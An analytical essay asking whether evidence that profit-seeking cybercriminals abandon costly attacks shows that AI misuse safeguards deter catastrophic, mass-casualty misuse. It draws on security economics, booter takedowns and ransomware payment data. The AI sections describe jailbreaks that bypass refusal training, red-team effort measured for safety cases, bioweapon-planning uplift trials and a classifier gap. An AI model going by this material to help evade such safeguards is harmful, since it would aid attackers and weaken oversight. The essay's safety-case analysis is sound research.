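# What cybercriminals' sensitivity to cost shows, and does not show, about catastrophic misuse of AI

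## The question and the terms it needs

Security economics is the study of how incentives shape attacks on computer systems and the defences against them. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* dates the field to around 2000, when researchers noticed that wrong incentives explained many security failures better than technical errors did. Researchers in the field who study attackers find that most want money and stop when an attack costs more than it earns, so fairly modest defences stop most of them. A patient, skilled attacker could often get past the same defences, but most victims never face one.

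Companies that build AI systems face what looks like much the same problem. Some users will try to use a capable model to cause harm, and the companies can make this harder but not impossible. Applied to AI, the finding suggests that safeguards stop most misuse, because they make misuse harder and most known attackers give up when they meet modest difficulty or expense. This seems reasonable for fraud, but it is doubtful for a person, group or state that wants to kill a great many people and will go to far more trouble than a thief would.

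### Why a developer would want the inference

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse of an AI system harder. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs), checks users' identities, bans accounts, and reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays people who report jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) and fixes the vulnerabilities they find.

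None of these safeguards is watertight. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that publicly known jailbreaks bypass the refusal training of most current models when no classifier backs it up. So the most a developer can honestly promise is that getting past its safeguards takes effort.

That promise has to go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The easiest safety case to make is that the model is not capable enough to help anyone do serious harm. Clymer and colleagues start with a developer who can no longer say this, because the model would give real help without its safeguards. The developer then hires a red team, people whose job is to evade the safeguards, and measures how long they need. If they need 80 hours, for example, the developer still has to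 answer the question Clymer and colleagues ask, "Is the effort required sufficient to dissuade misuse?"

A red team can measure the 80 hours, but not a would-be mass murderer's willingness to pay, meaning how many hours that person would put in before giving up. The cybercrime finding is attractive because it appears to supply this missing number from a large body of real attacks.

Company policy already calls for such arguments. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use certain chemical or biological weapons, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe with it. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its safeguards met a standard of robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model.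 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that explicitly allows the company to count monetary cost among the barriers to misuse, with the caveat, in a footnote, that this barrier may shrink as training and adapting models gets cheaper.

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in expected harm, that an AI system causes. In one trial that Anthropic reported, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on the graders' rubric, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Every plan still contained critical failures, and a score for a written plan does not directly measure the chance that a real attempt would succeed.

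Catastrophic misuse means the deliberate use of an AI system to help cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Developers set the threshold differently. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Clymer and colleagues do not fix a threshold, but suggest that a developer might use expected deaths per year or financial damage. A scam that empties a few thousand bank accounts is too small to count under any of these definitions.

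### Where it may break

The word "most" is probably the weakest part of the inference. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and safeguards turn away 990 of them. If all 1,000 are petty fraudsters of similar ability, losses fall by about 99%. But if the ten who keep going are the only ones who want mass casualties, the safeguards still stop 99% of misuse without stopping any of the catastrophic misuse.

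The term "known attackers" is also a problem. Researchers know most about people who attack often, and most of those people do it for a living. Attempts at mass killing are rare, so even a very good dataset on cybercrime may include almost nobody who would attempt one.

Safeguards may also raise the cost of misuse by less than the developer thinks. In February 2026, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The security blog ai.rud.is reported in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company later raised this rating, though not above "low", after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. An attacker who came across such a gap would have faced a lower cost than the safety case assumed.

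Much of this depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what means and to what end. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on AI and computer security, recommends that a threat model cover the feasibility and cost of misuse, the attackers' motives, incentives and capabilities, and concrete scenarios. Published threat models can differ widely. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), the attacker is technically sophisticated, wants money, and lacks mainly human labour. Such an attacker can tolerate a low success rate because AI makes each further attempt cheap. The attacker in Anthropic's February report is a non-expert who works on one biological project for months and needs dozens of good answers along the way, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is not much use. Anthropic says it is unsure what such people are like and how skilled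 they are.

### Three ways a cost can prevent an attack

A safeguard that adds six weeks of work to a project could stop three people in different ways. The first hears about it and never starts, or starts and decides it is not worth the trouble. This is deterrence, a decision not to try, or to stop, because the expected cost is too high. The second puts in the six weeks, and six more, and still cannot get usable help. This is incapacity, which means wanting to succeed but lacking the skill, time or money. The third would have succeeded eventually, but spends so long sending suspicious requests that the developer notices, closes the account and calls the police. This is delay, which gives others time to detect the attempt.

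Criminologists have long drawn part of this distinction. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, contrast deterrence with prevention, by which they mean removing the opportunity for a crime. An airport metal detector can do both, since it discourages some people and stops others at the gate. Dugan and colleagues do not try to separate the two effects in their data, which would be hard because neither an attack that nobody attempted nor one that failed early and quietly usually leaves a trace.

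The difference between deterrence and incapacity still matters a great deal for AI. Deterrence depends on what attackers want, so it is the most vulnerable to a change of motive. Incapacity may remain when the motive changes, since a fanatic may be just as incompetent as a thief. But a helpful AI system would undermine incapacity most directly, by supplying the missing skill.

Delay helps only if someone is watching and able to act. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month to respond when safeguards fail. In their example simulation, a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard takes three months to push risk over the acceptable level, so one month is fast enough. They call the underlying model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they say a month would be too slow against a harm that takes only a few days to bring about. Anthropic's argument also relies on misuse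 taking time. The company expects a weapons project to need sustained help, but it concedes that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help.

### Becker's rule

The usual starting point for thinking about cost and crime is the economist Gary Becker's essay of 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders differ from other people, on this account, "because their benefits and costs differ", and not in their basic motivation. Dugan and colleagues give the textbook version of the rule. An offence is attractive when

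p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost

where p is the chance of success as the offender sees it, the benefit is what success brings, and the cost is what failure brings, such as prison or a fine.

Suppose a fraudster would gain $10,000 if a scheme succeeded and lose the equivalent of $2,000 if it failed. With a 30% chance of success, the expected gain is $3,000 and the expected loss is $1,400, so the fraud is attractive. If the bank adds a check that cuts the chance of success to 10%, the expected gain falls to $1,000, the expected loss rises to $1,800, and the fraudster does something else. The break-even chance is one in six, so even a mediocre defence can be enough to deter this fraudster.

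The simple rule leaves out work that the offender must do whether or not the attack succeeds, and AI safeguards mostly impose extra work. Becker's comparison with other uses of time accounts for this work. At a 30% chance of success, the fraud is worth $1,600 on balance ($3,000 minus $1,400). If evading a safeguard takes two weeks and the fraudster values that time at more than $1,600, the fraud is not worth attempting. In this example, $1,600 is the fraudster's willingness to pay.

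An extremist might face the same $2,000 loss and the same 10% chance of success, but value success as highly as the fraudster would value $1 million. The expected gain is then $100,000 against an expected loss of $1,800, and the attack stays attractive until the chance of success drops to about 0.2%. The check that deterred the fraudster doesn't deter the extremist, though it still makes nine in ten attempts fail. It protects less well if the extremist can try many times, because seven independent tries at 10% give a better than even chance of at least one success. Stronger motivation raises willingness to pay but not ability to pay, so an extremist with $3,000 still can't carry out an attack that needs $5,000 of equipment.

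Becker's rule also applies to people who want something other than money. Becker defines the income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so revenge, glory or the advance of a cause can all count as benefits. This makes the rule very general and not very informative for the present question. Terrorists who plan rationally may still not be stopped by a modest cost, and some cost may stop even fanatics. Dugan and colleagues expected terrorists to deliberate carefully but respond less than other hijackers to the threat of punishment, with the suicide bomber as the obvious example, and the rule is consistent with this. Whether a cost deters an attacker depends on the values entered into the rule, which can only come from evidence about particular kinds of attacker.

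### Motive and resources

The table below separates how much an attacker wants to succeed from how much the attacker can spend, two things people often confuse. Each cell gives one familiar kind of attacker. "Ideology" here includes the political aims of states.

| | Poor | Well funded |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit** | A lone scammer who sends phishing emails | A ransomware gang with paid staff |
| **Ideology** | A lone extremist | A state-sponsored hacking group |

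Developers already encounter a wide range of these people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including fraud, surveillance, cyber operations and biological misuse. The news outlet WDBO noted that the actors ranged from spyware vendors and "politically motivated individuals" to state-sponsored propagandists. Because Anthropic's report consists of case studies, it is good evidence that each kind of actor exists but poor evidence of how common each is.

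Research on cybercrime divides this table by motive, while AI developers' safety arguments tend to divide it by resources. The cybercrime finding covers the top row, attackers who want money. Clymer and colleagues build their safety case around the novice actor, a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, whatever their motive. Anthropic's policy likewise ranges from individuals and small teams, through a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, to groups backed by top-tier states. A claim about novices covers the left-hand column. It overlaps with the cybercrime finding in one cell, the poor attacker who wants money, which is the cell least likely to produce a catastrophe.

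Developers want to say that their safeguards hold against lone extremists, but the finding about cybercriminals does not cover them. Poverty and inexperience may stop a lone extremist whom deterrence would not, but Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against relying on this. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive, and they argue that safety assessments which count on a lack of hands-on skill may create a false sense of security. The differences in what groups can do are not fixed either. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for models that could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit, and such a model would give a poorer group some of the expertise that only a richer one could otherwise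 buy.

### Three positions

People who accept the inference argue that attackers seeking mass harm also run short of time, money and patience, so safeguards deter many of them and prevent most of the rest from finishing. People who reject it argue that the finding describes thieves, and that a determined attacker will persist through expense and effort that would stop a thief, more easily still if AI supplies the missing skill. Others would let a developer claim that safeguards work against a specific class of attacker, such as novices, only where there is evidence about that class.

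## Why attackers who want money give up: the economic model

Computer security has traditionally assumed one defender and one attacker. The attacker tries every way in that he knows until one works, so the defender has to block them all. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, accepts this reasoning for some targets but points out that it can't describe the internet as a whole. About two billion people were online when he was writing. Even if there had been two million attackers, which would make cybercriminals about a third as common as software developers, there would have been a thousand users for each attacker. Most users ignored most security advice, yet most were not regularly harmed.

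Herley's explanation is that most of the attacks a thief could carry out would lose money.

### The profit constraint

On this account an attack is worth making only if

E{G} − C > 0

where G is the gain from an attack, E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including the failures, and C is the cost of an attempt. This is close to Becker's rule, except that the emphasis moves from punishment to work. If an attempt takes $50 worth of effort and a success brings in $1,000, more than one attempt in 20 has to succeed.

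C has to cover choosing whom to attack, getting access to something, and turning that access into money. Herley complains that security research has dealt mainly with getting access, although the other two steps often make an attack unprofitable.

Turning access into money is hard. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password usually needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before banks start reversing the payments. Thieves cannot recruit mules in bulk the way they steal passwords, which would explain why stolen bank details reportedly sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. Access to hijacked home computers was worth even less, selling for roughly $100 to $180 per thousand machines. The network that sent a third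 of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million.

These prices are old. Herley mentions ransomware only as one possible strategy, but it has since become a large business, so turning access into money is probably easier now. The constraint applies whatever the prices are, but they affect how many attacks it rules out.

### Attacks that scale

One way to keep C low is to attack everybody at once. Herley calls an attack scalable if

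C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

where C(N) is now the total cost of attacking N people and the sign ≪ means "is much smaller than". Doubling the number of targets adds very little to the bill. Phishing emails are like this, and so are viruses that spread by themselves. For every other kind of attack the cost grows in proportion to the number of people attacked.

Most types of attack are in the second group, because it includes any attack that takes even a little of the attacker's time for each target. An attacker has to be in the room to read a password over someone's shoulder, and has to find out about a pet to guess a password from its name. At an hour per person, a million people would take one attacker about 500 working years. Some frauds are scalable only at first. Sending the Nigerian prince email to millions of people costs almost nothing, but the scammer then has to work on each person who replies.

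Scalable attacks have their own drawback, because anything sent to millions of people gets noticed. Defenders learn what to block, and other criminals copy the method and compete for the same victims. Defenders can also try to make an attack unscalable by adding a small cost per target. A charge of a fraction of a cent per email would hardly affect an ordinary user but would make a mailing to 100 million addresses expensive.

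An attacker who puts effort into each target reaches far fewer people and has to earn more from each. Herley argued in an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that this works only if a few people are worth a great deal and the attacker can tell who they are.

### Finding someone worth attacking

Telling who they are is the hard part. Call a person viable if an attack on them would succeed and would bring in more than it cost. An attacker can't observe this directly and has to guess from signs such as address or occupation. Let d be the share of the population that is viable, and T the share of attacks that must pay off for the attacker to break even. Herley uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that the attacker needs signs for which

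P(signs | viable) / P(signs | not viable) ≥ T / d

The left-hand side is how many times more common the signs are among viable people than among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 must pay off, then T / d is (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000), which is 500.

It may help to count people. A city of one million contains 100 viable victims. Suppose that all 100 show the signs the attacker is looking for. For one attack in 20 to pay, the attacker can afford 1,900 wasted attacks, so at most 1,900 of the other 999,900 residents may show the same signs. That is about 0.19% of them. (The exact ratio here is 526, because Herley's formula is an approximation for small probabilities.)

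Very few real tests are this good. Herley gives the example of mammograms, which in one study flagged about 94% of the women who had cancer and 6.5% of those who did not, a ratio of 14.5. Surgeons deciding whether to remove an appendix did worse, with a ratio of 7.8. An attacker with a test as good as the mammogram would pick out 94 of the city's viable victims along with about 65,000 other people, and roughly one attack in 690 would make money.

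The attacker can be choosier and target only the people with the strongest signs of being viable, but this means passing over most of the viable victims. Herley considers a case where one person in 100,000 is viable and one attack in ten must make money. With his illustrative test, the attacker would attack fewer than 1% of the viable victims. When viable victims are rarer, there are fewer of them to attack, and the attacker can profitably pursue a smaller share of them. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the version published in *Communications of the ACM*, a tenfold fall in the density of profitable targets generally leaves the attacker more than ten times worse off.

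One of Herley's figures overstates the effect. He considers signs that give a 90% chance of having found a viable victim when one person in 100 is viable, and says the same signs give only a 0.09% chance when one in 100,000 is viable. He gets 0.09% by using the approximation, which works only for small probabilities, on the 90% figure. The full version of Bayes' theorem gives about 0.9%. His argument still holds, because 0.9% is far too low for an attacker who needs one attack in 20 to pay.

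Attackers also can't easily learn to recognize viable victims, because they would first have to find many of them to learn from. Defenders can make the problem worse by adding decoys. A bank could open fake accounts to waste the time of people trying to break into them, and anyone who answers a scam email with no intention of paying wastes the scammer's time in the same way.

### Why most people go unharmed

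Together, these constraints suggest why so many careless people are never robbed. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) explain this by distinguishing weakest-link from sum-of-effort defences. The terms come from the economics of public goods, which *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* applies to computer security. In a weakest-link defence, safety depends on the worst-protected point, as a town behind a sea wall depends on the wall's lowest stretch. In a sum-of-effort defence, safety depends on everyone's combined effort, as it would if the town had to bail out the water with buckets.

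A person facing one attacker who will try everything is only as safe as their weakest defence. An attacker who targets millions of people faces their combined effort, because the attack has to be profitable on average across all of them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. A thief who knew the name could get into the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

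Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a thief targets a million accounts, that discovering the name for each one costs $1, and that the name opens 200 of them, with a gain of $1,000 from each. The thief spends $1 million to make $200,000. Each of the 200 account holders had a very bad password, and any of them would have been an excellent target for a thief who knew this in advance.

This also means that people protect each other without meaning to. Suppose a scam costs $1 per person and brings in $1,000 per success. It breaks even at one success in 1,000, so if two people in every 1,000 fall for it, the scammer makes money. If better software or advice protects two-thirds of those people, the scammer loses money and stops, and the remaining third are safe although nothing about them has changed. But they are safe only from this sort of attacker. Someone who has already picked out one of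 them for another reason needs to research only that person, for example by finding out their dog's name.

### Why attackers reuse old exploits

The costs described so far are per attack. Some attacks also need a large investment up front. A vulnerability is a flaw in a piece of software, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it. Building a reliable exploit takes skill and time, but the attacker can then reuse it many times.

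An early model of this is due to Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*. They imagine a thief who robs one organisation after another through the same unreported flaw, until a victim notices how the thief is getting in and the software's maker fixes it. If all the victims are alike, the exploit is worth

(chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × punishment) ÷ chance that one use exposes the flaw

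Suppose each theft has a 50% chance of yielding $10,000 and a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $100,000. A theft is then worth $4,000 on average. If each use has a 10% chance of revealing the flaw, the exploit is worth $40,000. If victims start sharing information and that chance rises to 20%, the exploit is worth only $20,000, even though each theft is as easy as before. A thief who would have spent $30,000 on finding such a flaw no longer has a reason to.

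In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), a thief who already has one exploit pays for another only when the new one, after its cost, is worth more than what the old one can still earn. Suppose the old exploit still works on 400,000 machines worth 10 cents each, or $40,000 in total. A new one would work on 500,000 machines, worth $50,000, but would cost $30,000 to develop, leaving $20,000. The thief keeps using the old exploit until users have updated enough machines that it works on fewer than 200,000.

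Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this into a fuller model of mass attackers. "Work averse" means that effort is costly to them, so they won't build something new while something old is doing well enough. Under the condition that Allodi and colleagues print, the attacker sees a benefit in developing a new exploit when

C(v|V) / (rN) ≤ [δ / (λ + δ)] × [θ(V∪{v}) − θ(V)]

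The symbols are as follows:

- V is the set of vulnerabilities the attacker can already exploit, and v is the new one.
- C(v|V) is the one-off cost of building an exploit for v, given what the attacker already has.
- N is the total number of machines that could be targets, and r is the average revenue per machine over a unit of time.
- θ(V) is the share of the N machines open to the old exploits, and θ(V∪{v}) is the share open to the old and new ones together. The difference is the share that only the new exploit can reach.
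- λ is the rate at which users patch their machines or otherwise protect them.
- δ is the attacker's discount rate, which is higher for someone who cares less about future income.

There is a slip in this formula. The units are a warning sign, because the left-hand side is a length of time and the right-hand side is a plain number. The proof is in a preprint of the article, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, and in its last steps a δ that multiplies the cost goes missing from one line to the next. Restoring it gives

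C(v|V) < rN × [θ(V∪{v}) − θ(V)] / (λ + δ)

The right-hand side is the present value of all the income from machines that only the new exploit can reach, allowing for users gradually patching them. The exploit is worth building if it costs less than that.

Suppose a new exploit lets an attacker capture another 5% of a million machines, each worth $1 a year. The extra income starts at a rate of $50,000 a year. With λ at 1.8 and δ at 0.2 per year, the corrected formula makes the exploit worth building if it costs less than $25,000. For an attacker who is twice as impatient (δ at 0.4), that limit falls to about $22,700. The formula as printed puts the limit at $5,000 and raises it to about $9,000 for the more impatient attacker, which is backwards, because impatient people should be less willing to invest.

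The slip does not change the direction of the predictions about cost. With or without it, an attacker is less likely to build an exploit that is expensive or that opens up few new machines. If the attacker already has an exploit for a given version of a program, a second flaw in that version adds no machines, so an exploit for it isn't worth paying for. Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that mass attackers would use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to add new exploits. They tested these predictions on attack records from the security company Symantec.

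The mathematics gives weaker support to the prediction that attackers will be slow. Under the corrected condition, an attacker should build a single new exploit immediately if it is profitable and never if it isn't. To get a date in between, Allodi and colleagues add a rule that the attacker acts once the benefit of waiting longer has shrunk to the revenue from one machine. This rule is more a convenience than a finding about attackers, so the exact delays it produces are weak evidence of how long attackers wait.

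### Where the models stop

Herley states that if the gain is unbounded or the cost is zero, E{G} − C > 0 rules out no attacks, and the defender must again block every possible one. He doesn't think either case arises in financial crime. No theft brings in an infinite amount. He calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort" and argues that if any attack were free, criminals would use it on everyone all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is.

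But the constraint can stop mattering long before either extreme. In the city where one person in 10,000 was viable and each attack cost $50, the attacker needed very good signs because a success brought in only $1,000. The attacker could choose victims at random and still profit if a success brought in more than $500,000, or if the gain stayed at $1,000 and the cost of an attack fell below 10 cents. At $50 an attack, the attacker spends an average of $500,000 before the first success, which most people don't have, compared with $1,000 at 10 cents an attack.

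Herley also restricts the argument to people who want money, partly because the others can skip one of the three jobs. Someone who wants to deface a website or embarrass a celebrity has succeeded as soon as they get in. He discusses the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours taking over his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiping his devices. Honan thought himself lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account, but Herley replies that they would probably have been disappointed if they had tried to make money from what they had. The attack happened even though it made little sense as a business. Herley leaves it as an open research question which targets are most at risk from attackers with other motives, and he accepts that the traditional model suits high-assurance settings, where a defender tries to block everything. Schechter and Smith make a similar distinction,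 assuming that thieves, "in contrast to adversaries such as terrorists", won't stage attacks that they expect to lose money on.

Allodi and colleagues limit their model by how attackers work. It covers mass attackers and leaves out the specialised groups that study a few valuable targets, find flaws nobody else knows about and tailor the whole attack to the victim. They want the model not to depend on where attackers come from or what drives them, and they say that revenue could be admiration on hacker forums as well as money. In the preprint, they note that targeted attacks have fixed costs too, but say it is unclear whether a variant of the model could capture them.

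Allodi and colleagues' model, like Herley's, includes the all-powerful attacker as a special case, when the cost of a new exploit goes to zero. They concede that their attackers may not be work averse. Perhaps only a handful of people can write working exploits, and those people are busy. Mass attackers would then reuse old exploits because they can't get new ones, not because the cost deters them. Allodi and colleagues think this is unlikely, because many sellers compete in underground markets for exploits, but they say that ruling it out would require identifying the developers and watching them work.

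In 2015, Allodi and Massacci did not try to model what they call the "dedicated" attacker, who wants to get into one particular system and may be willing to develop new attacks to do it. They argued that nobody can predict what such a person wants or whom they will attack, and that there is little or no data to test a model against.

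## What cybercrime data show about mass, targeted and state attackers

The economic model predicts that attackers who want money will reuse what they have, avoid work and leave when an attack stops making money. Researchers can check this fairly well for people who attack millions of machines, less well for people who pick one victim, and hardly at all for states. If stronger motives and larger resources make attackers less sensitive to cost, then cost should generally affect mass attackers most, targeted attackers less and states least.

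### Mass attackers and old exploits

Earlier studies had found that web attackers used only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities listed in public databases. To see whether aversion to work could explain this, Allodi and colleagues used records from Symantec's security software on more than a million machines, covering up to three years for each. They couldn't observe when attackers adopted a new exploit, so they measured the time between pairs of attacks on the same machine.

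If attackers dislike work, the second attack should usually exploit the same vulnerability as the first. It should less often exploit a vulnerability in a different version of the same program, and almost never a different vulnerability in the same version.

Repeats were the most common pair for every type of software, as predicted. The rest of the predicted order held for plug-ins, but for servers the two rarer pairs were too close to tell apart, and for office programs neither appeared. In Internet Explorer, second exploits for the same version were more common than predicted because of a single pair of vulnerabilities whose exploits had nearly identical code. This fits the model quite well, since an exploit that takes almost no work to write is worth writing even if it earns little.

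For about 800 days after an attack, a machine was more likely to receive a repeat of that attack than one on a new vulnerability. Even when two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit in about 20% of cases.

This is good evidence that mass attackers as a group were slow to change their methods, but weaker evidence that cost was the reason. A self-spreading worm can keep attacking for years after its makers lose interest, so some of the repeats probably happened without anyone choosing them. Allodi and colleagues' regression also explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked.

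Allodi and colleagues collected the data in July 2013, so the 800-day figure is a poor guide to how fast attackers move now. Even in 2013, it did not describe the specialised groups that the model leaves out. These groups carry out a small fraction of all attacks, so the figure would hardly change if they wrote a new exploit for every victim.

### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Police believe most of the customers are minors, who commonly use the attacks to knock an opponent out of an online game. Few customers are likely to put up with much trouble or risk, so they are a good test of what happens when the police make attacks harder or riskier to buy.

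Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), modelled the weekly number of attacks worldwide from June 2016 to April 2019. After allowing for the upward trend and seasonal patterns such as school holidays, they found five falls that these did not explain, each close to a known event.

| Event | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
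| A court sentences a man over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing and arrests linked to Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Some of the matches could be coincidences, because Collier and colleagues found the falls first and matched them to events afterwards. Other well-publicised court cases had no visible effect. But the December 2018 result has independent support from *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019), which used traffic records from internet providers and also found a temporary, though smaller, fall.

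After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for about four weeks. Collier and colleagues attribute the rise to revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation. On their account, the takedown gave these attackers a reason to attack as well as making attacks harder.

Most of these events removed services, so we can't tell from them whether customers were frightened off or had nowhere to go. A British advertising campaign is a cleaner test of deterrence because it removed no booters. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew slightly faster than before. This comparison assumes that most customers attack people in their own country, which seems likely for gamers.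 According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

Inconvenience also seems to deter customers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had been paying through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably stayed profitable anyway.

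Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation. In December 2022, police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Attacks fell by 20–40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. These figures may overstate the effect of the seizures, because two of the four datasets also show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

Of the 48 booters in the first seizure, 23 never came back, and half of the other 25 were running again within 19 hours. In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, including nine that had returned from the first seizure. All 11 came back, typically within two days, and the number of attacks hardly changed. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only weakly committed operators, although they think more waves might have worn down the rest.

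Eleven booters is a small sample, and the police were bound to find some of the most stubborn operators among those still in business. That selection also makes it hard to extrapolate from the first wave, which removed nearly half of the booters it hit. Its success rate did not predict how the remaining booters would respond to the same treatment.

The booters that returned after the first wave drew 80–90% fewer visits than before, yet attacks recovered, so many customers had presumably switched to other services or methods. After the 2018 takedown, the largest surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market.

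### Ransomware gangs

Ransomware gangs extort money from organisations by encrypting their files, or by stealing them and threatening to publish them. These gangs have more skill and more to gain than a teenager who subscribes to a booter service. Recent data on them test a different part of the model, because the main change has been in how much an attack earns.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has reported a steep fall in the share of ransomware victims who pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts the share at 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. The number of attacks that gangs claimed still rose by 50% in 2025, although a fall like this should have driven many of them out of business if they were close to breaking even.

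Ransomware gangs' total income probably barely changed in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports a fall, but it compares an early count for 2025 with a more complete count for 2024. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Chainalysis had traced about $820 million for 2025 and expected this to reach $900 million as it identified more payments. Its count for 2024 had grown in the same way, from $813 million to $892 million. If income was flat while claimed attacks rose 50%, the gangs earned about a third less per attack.

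The gangs may have carried on partly because attacks are cheap. SANS, a security training organisation, cites a Chainalysis estimate that criminals were offering access to a victim's network for about $671 on average in 2025. The median ransom payment that year was nearly $60,000, so if access were the only cost, a gang would break even when one victim in 89 paid that amount. Real attacks also need staff, software and negotiators, but the payment rate could still have fallen a long way before the gangs lost money.

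The same pattern has continued in 2026. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter and a rise in the number of active gangs.

Counts of claimed attacks may be inflated, because they rely on the gangs' own claims and a gang that is struggling to get paid has a reason to exaggerate. The fall in payment rates is also disputed. The security company Sophos reported in 2026 that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to its four-year average. That figure leaves out victims who suffered only data theft, who seem much less willing to pay. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, a firm that handles ransomware cases, reports that 15% of such victims paid in the second quarter of 2026. A shift from encryption to theft could therefore explain some of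 the disagreement.

Coveware's figures also suggest that some gangs have changed their methods. The median payment among its clients halved between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $150,000, while the average rose by 176% to $1.88 million. A few very large payments raised the average, and a major source of them was Silent Ransom, a group that attacks law firms. Its members phone employees and pretend to be IT support. In some cases they have walked into the office and talked staff into giving them access to a computer.

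By October, several groups were doing this kind of work. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warned senior partners that attackers were studying their profiles on their firms' websites to prepare tailored calls. Attackers can largely tell who is worth attacking because law firms publish the names, specialities and direct phone numbers of people who hold valuable secrets.

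It's hard to prove that falling payment rates caused this shift, since the calls might have been profitable anyway. But the shift is consistent with displacement, because some attackers put more effort into fewer, richer victims when the cheap method earned less.

### One login check, three kinds of attacker

The studies so far each deal with a different crime, so it is hard to compare their attackers. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examines several kinds of hijacker facing the same defence, the login challenges Google uses to ask for further proof of identity when someone tries to sign in to an account. The hijackers were bots trying passwords automatically, phishers who had tricked people into revealing their passwords, or targeted attackers who had singled out a particular account. Two of the challenges gave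 enough data to compare all three.

| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "yes" on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code sent to the phone by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |

Text-message codes failed to stop 4% of the phishers' attempts and 24% of the targeted attackers', a rate six times as high. If each attempt were independent, a targeted attacker would have about a 56% chance of getting past at least one of three such challenges, compared with about 12% for a phisher.

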